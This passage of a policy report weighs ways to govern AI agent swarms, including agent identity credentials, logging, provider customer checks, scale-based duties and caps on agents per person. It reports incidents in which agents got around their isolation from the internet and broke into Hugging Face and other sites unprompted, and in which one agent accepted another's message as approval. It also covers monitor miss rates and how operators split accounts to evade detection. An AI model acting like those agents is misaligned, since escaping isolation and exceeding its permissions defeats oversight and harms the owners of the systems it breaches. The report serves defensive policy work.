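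The burden would fall mainly on large developers, which already have to report some incidents. Operators would have no new duties, so the only thing they could evade is detection. An operator who splits the work between two companies' models, as the hacker on Cairn apparently did, could leave each developer seeing only part of it.

### Whose agent is this?

Another approach is to link every agent to someone responsible for it. The US standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) outlined a possible NIST project to tie agents to specific users and trace their actions back to a human's approval.

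A working system would give each agent a digital credential that states which agent it is, who it acts for and what it may do. A database would check the credential before letting the agent in. The project would build on standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

Requiring approvals to be signed with a person's credential might have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent treated another's "GO" message as authorisation. Software enforcing that rule would have rejected the message. But the agents had already found a way around their isolation from the internet, so they might have got around this check too.

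Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside organisations and leave "external agents from untrusted sources", which would include a hacker's swarm, for possible later work. Reid and colleagues also exclude cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Their work is useful to a company that wants to control its own agents, but it doesn't cover how a shop could identify the person attacking it.

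Progress has also been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 responses to its paper, but that the demonstration project was still being planned in November.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, which would push this work forward. Under the bill, NIST would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, and cutting off its access (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The agency would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors, however, would have to build the safeguards into how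 they buy and use agents.

An inventory of the agents that belong on a company's network could help it spot an intruder's agents. In the credential theft that Google investigated, the attacker's agents ran inside an organisation the attacker had already hacked.

The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two internet infrastructure companies, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox, whose business is the domain name system (the internet's address book), particularly likes the idea of using that system to find agents. These companies would probably sell more if Congress adopted the idea, though it may still be a good one.

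Srinivasan would go further and require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Each entry would include which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. If agents from companies X, Y and Z together wrecked a database, the owner could trace the bad instruction to its source. The log would identify the developers but not the freelancer who started the swarm. Legislators could fix that by requiring each entry to identify the operator too.

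Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If each message averaged 2,000 characters, the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm would take up about 5.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a hiring swarm's logs would contain thousands of people's job applications, and somebody would have to protect them.

Engineers can make altered logs easy to spot by adding to each entry a code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes one entry, the later codes no longer match. But a criminal can delete the whole log or never keep one.

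### Singapore's framework

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance on who is accountable for an agent. Digital minister Josephine Teo launched the guidance at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that deploy agents and creates no new legal duties.

The latest version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends giving each agent a unique identity connected to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". In a swarm, connecting agents to a supervising agent works only if the chain ends with a person. If 499 agents are connected to a lead agent that is connected to no one, the organisation can list its agents but has no one to hold accountable. The framework also advises people not to give agents more access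 than they have themselves.

IMDA accepts that watching every agent continuously is "impractical at scale". It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests that organisations track reviewers' rejection rates and response times.

One of its examples is Dayos, a software company that replaced its ticketing system for IT requests with an agent. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. Dayos says the change cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, which suggests a company can keep people in charge of risky decisions and still save money. The example doesn't include an error rate, so it is hard to know how well the reviewing works.

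The framework also recommends using agents to monitor other agents. Anthropic's automatic approval system missed 17% of the cases where an agent overstepped. If two monitors each had that miss rate and failed independently, both would miss about 3% of cases (0.17 × 0.17). Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same cases, so the combined rate could be much closer to 17%. Using different models for the agents and their monitors should help, though it costs more and gives a second company access to the data.

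A member of Singapore's parliament, Tin Pei Ling, has proposed a national registry for checking an agent's identity and what it may do. The government supports the aim but hasn't committed to a registry. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) quotes minister Jasmin Lau's reply: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Singapore is first running narrower projects, including one that would verify an agent's authority before a financial transaction goes through. Financial transactions seem a sensible place to start because a bank, unlike the target of a hack, can refuse to move money for an agent it can't identify.

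### Checking customers and linking their accounts

Banks have to verify their customers and look for suspicious patterns, which is called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government ensure companies that rent out computing power do the same. The scheme was mainly meant to oversee the development of powerful models and close loopholes in export controls. To find swarms, the checks would also have to cover companies that sell access to finished models.

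In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that such a rule could extend to companies that sell access to AI models. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it would benefit from that extension.

Some checks are already happening. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. The Office of Congressman Lieu says that under the AI Kill Switch Act, a large provider with no way to suspend risky accounts could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

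Identity checks are not enough if one operator can use thousands of accounts. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* cites Anthropic's figures on rivals that collected its models' answers to copy them. The rivals made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, which is unremarkable for a regular user. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. A swarm operator could split work across accounts in the same way, although these cases did not involve agent swarms.

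A provider can find such groups by looking for accounts that pay with the same card, log in from the same device or send nearly identical instructions. This is probably the best defence against splitting, but it also flags innocent people. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, 100 of which belong to criminal swarms. A system that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 criminal accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Automatically banning all of them would be hard to defend, so the provider should slow them down and have a person review them.

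Anthropic had also developed a system for detecting account abuse in Asian time zones. Okta reports that Anthropic planned to remove the system because the company had developed other detection methods. Where somebody lives is weak evidence of a crime, and a system like this can put millions of lawful users under suspicion.

Checks matched to risk would be fairer. Didit, which also sells identity checks, gives the example of two customers. One is a developer with a $5 spending cap. The other is a new customer who wants 50 times the usual quota and pays with a card seen on nine other accounts. Only the second needs to show a passport. At Didit's price of 33 cents a check, verifying 20,000 accounts would cost $6,600. For lawful users, the price matters less than the risk that someone steals their documents, or that a journalist or dissident can no longer use a model anonymously.

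Stolen keys get around the identity check, as GTG-50029 showed. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes malware, sometimes disguised as a video game, that collects keys and login tokens from a browser. These let an attacker into the account without a password. Providers could limit the damage with keys that expire quickly or work only from the customer's own network. They could also ask the owner to confirm a sudden change in activity, such as a small accounting firm's account scanning political parties' websites at 3 a.m. The GTG-50029 campaign lasted a month, which was long enough to notice such a change.

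Operators can also move between providers. Okta notes that services reselling access may connect to several providers, so they can keep running when one provider closes their account. Providers could share warnings, but a mistaken warning could cut an innocent business off from every major model.

### Duties above a certain scale

A legislature could also put duties directly on people who run large swarms, such as naming a responsible person, keeping logs for six months and testing that they can stop every agent. These duties would fill the gap in the EU AI Act for a careless operator who uses 300 agents to find sales leads.

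The American bills mostly apply their size thresholds to developers, while the closest Singaporean example covers an industry at any scale. Under guidelines from October, financial institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they provide, even if another company built or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

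There is some research on what people might accept, but it isn't strong evidence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents representing simulated people hold 1,000 discussions about swarms. The ideas raised included human approval for high-stakes actions. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the researchers switched to a different task to find real disagreement.

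The hardest part is choosing what to measure:

| Operation | Agents | Spending on AI | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm | About 10,000 | Several million dollars | Little that OpenAI has reported |
| The Chinese dating-app studio | Unknown, but they played 4,700 characters | Unknown | 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| The hacker on Cairn | Unknown | About $5,000 | Attacks on more than 1,200 sites |
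| The freelancer's hiring swarm | 300 | Probably modest | Few messages, but thousands of applicants |

Counting agents would single out the mathematicians, just as a spending test would. A better test would count actions that reach outsiders, such as messages, purchases and login attempts. Suppose the threshold were 100,000 of these a month. An agent that takes 50 actions every 20 minutes, day and night, takes 108,000 in 30 days. If 1% of those actions reached outsiders, about 93 such agents together would cross the threshold. The dating-app studio would have crossed it in about 14 hours.

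The hiring swarm mostly reads, so it would probably stay below that limit. The law would therefore also need to count the people affected by the swarm's decisions.

Operators could try to stay under a threshold by splitting a swarm across accounts or companies. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking a deposit into smaller amounts to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was legally obtained. A swarm law could similarly treat accounts under common control as one and punish deliberate splitting.

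A thief won't register, but the duties could still help a prosecutor. An operator who told the agents to "maximise revenue" and then deleted the logs may escape a hacking charge. If the law required operators to keep those logs, deleting them would itself be an offence.

Compliance would mean more paperwork for lawful operators. If it cost €5,000 a year, a freelancer with a turnover of €80,000 would spend over 6% of it, while a firm with €8 million would spend less than 0.1%. Legislators could reduce the difference by requiring AI providers to include logging and a stop button in their products. Compulsory insurance would increase operators' costs.

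### A limit on agents per person

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, wants to outlaw large swarms. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", which is close to the limit of 11 in the earlier fan-out example. He also thinks humans have to do the monitoring, so adding AI monitors wouldn't justify a larger swarm.

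His main examples are OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and other sites without being told to. A cap of ten agents makes more sense there than against criminals. A company like OpenAI would probably obey it, and ten agents couldn't have formed a message board with 1,200 participants. Someone already willing to commit hundreds of online break-ins is unlikely to obey the cap.

Even a criminal who obeyed the cap could do a lot of damage. If each of the Cairn hacker's 1,200 attempts took 23 hours, as a successful one typically did, ten agents, each attacking one site at a time, would finish in 115 days. The delay would give defenders time to react, but it wouldn't prevent the attacks.

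The burden on lawful users would be enormous. The Navier–Stokes swarm would have needed 1,000 supervisors at any one time. With one supervisor and ten agents, the same work would have taken about ten years. Davenport points out that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its agents had accessed a human researcher's data. That is a real concern, but a rule about data access would address it more directly.

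Businesses would also struggle. Microsoft's *AI at work* predicts that every employee will manage a pool of agents. *Fewer Than 15 Agents. That Was the Average in 2025* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a Salesforce finding that companies run 12 agents on average, and a Gartner forecast of more than 150,000 per large company by 2028. At ten agents per person, 150,000 agents would need 15,000 supervisors. The forecast may well be wrong, and these figures may count types of agent instead of running copies. One customer service agent can have 1,000 copies running.

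That ambiguity would also make a cap easy to avoid. IMDA notes that one agent can call another as a tool, so an operator with 500 agents could claim to run one agent with 499 tools.

American drone law offers a more flexible model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally lets one person fly only one small drone at a time, but it can waive that limit if the operator shows that flying more would be safe. Companies use these waivers to put on light shows with hundreds of drones. In August 2025 the FAA also proposed rules for longer flights that would depend on fleet size. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones under a fairly simple permit, but a larger fleet would need a certificate and closer oversight.

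A waiver for agents could require isolation from the internet, spending limits and a tested way to stop all the agents. A mathematics swarm would probably qualify. But the FAA tells drone applicants to allow up to 90 days for a decision, and OpenAI's agents finished their proof in 88 hours, so regulators would need standard permits that operators could get almost immediately.

Drones are also easier to regulate than AI agents. A light show follows a planned route over a closed area, and anybody nearby can see if it goes wrong. OpenAI's Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated too, and a waiver application describing that test might have looked safe.

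Military experience supports the worry about overload, though not necessarily the cap. The US Air Force wants pilots to work with several uncrewed aircraft, and Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey has warned of a "massive cognitive load" on operators (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He proposes better tools and simpler displays.

### How the proposals cope with evasion

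| Proposal | Downloaded model | Stolen keys | Split accounts | Privacy | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrafted autonomy conditions | Little help, because the developer can't see the crime | The developer reports what it finds, whoever owns the key | Helps if the developer links the accounts | Developers may read more of their customers' work | No new duties |
| Identity and logging | A criminal can leave out both | The thief may appear to be the victim | Helps if credentials name the operator | Connects people to everything their agents do | Cheap to store, harder to keep secure |
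| Customer checks | Work at cloud companies, but not on private hardware | The identity check points to the victim; monitoring may help | Works well if providers compare accounts | Collects identity documents and activity data | Small fees, but a false alarm can stop work |
| Duties by scale | Apply in law, but are hard to enforce | Provider records may name the wrong operator | Works if the law combines linked accounts | Creates records that authorities can demand | Expensive for small firms above the threshold |
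| Cap on agents | Applies in law, but is hard to enforce | The extra agents count against the victim | Easy to avoid without customer checks | Requires a count of each person's agents | Could close businesses that depend on swarms |

Linking accounts would probably help most against the swarms that investigators know about, because many of them ran at least partly on commercial models. Redrafting the autonomy conditions would be an easy addition, and it would require providers to report more of what they found. Duties based on scale are better suited to careless businesses than to thieves. A strict cap seems unlikely to do enough good to justify its burdens, but a permit system for the largest swarms might.

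Downloaded models are the hardest case, but running a large swarm on one takes a lot of hardware. The 1,000-agent swarm in the earlier example needs about 2 × 10^16 operations a second. A high-end AI chip can do around 10^15, and if it achieves 40% of that, the swarm needs at least 50 chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would cost $1.25 million. Most operators would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could check the operators' identities.

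A smaller campaign would give a cloud company little reason to look closely at the customer. By the earlier estimate, the hacker on Cairn used about 2 × 10^20 operations, or less than six days of one chip's time. A large model would need several chips, which would finish sooner. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the campaign would cost about $420.
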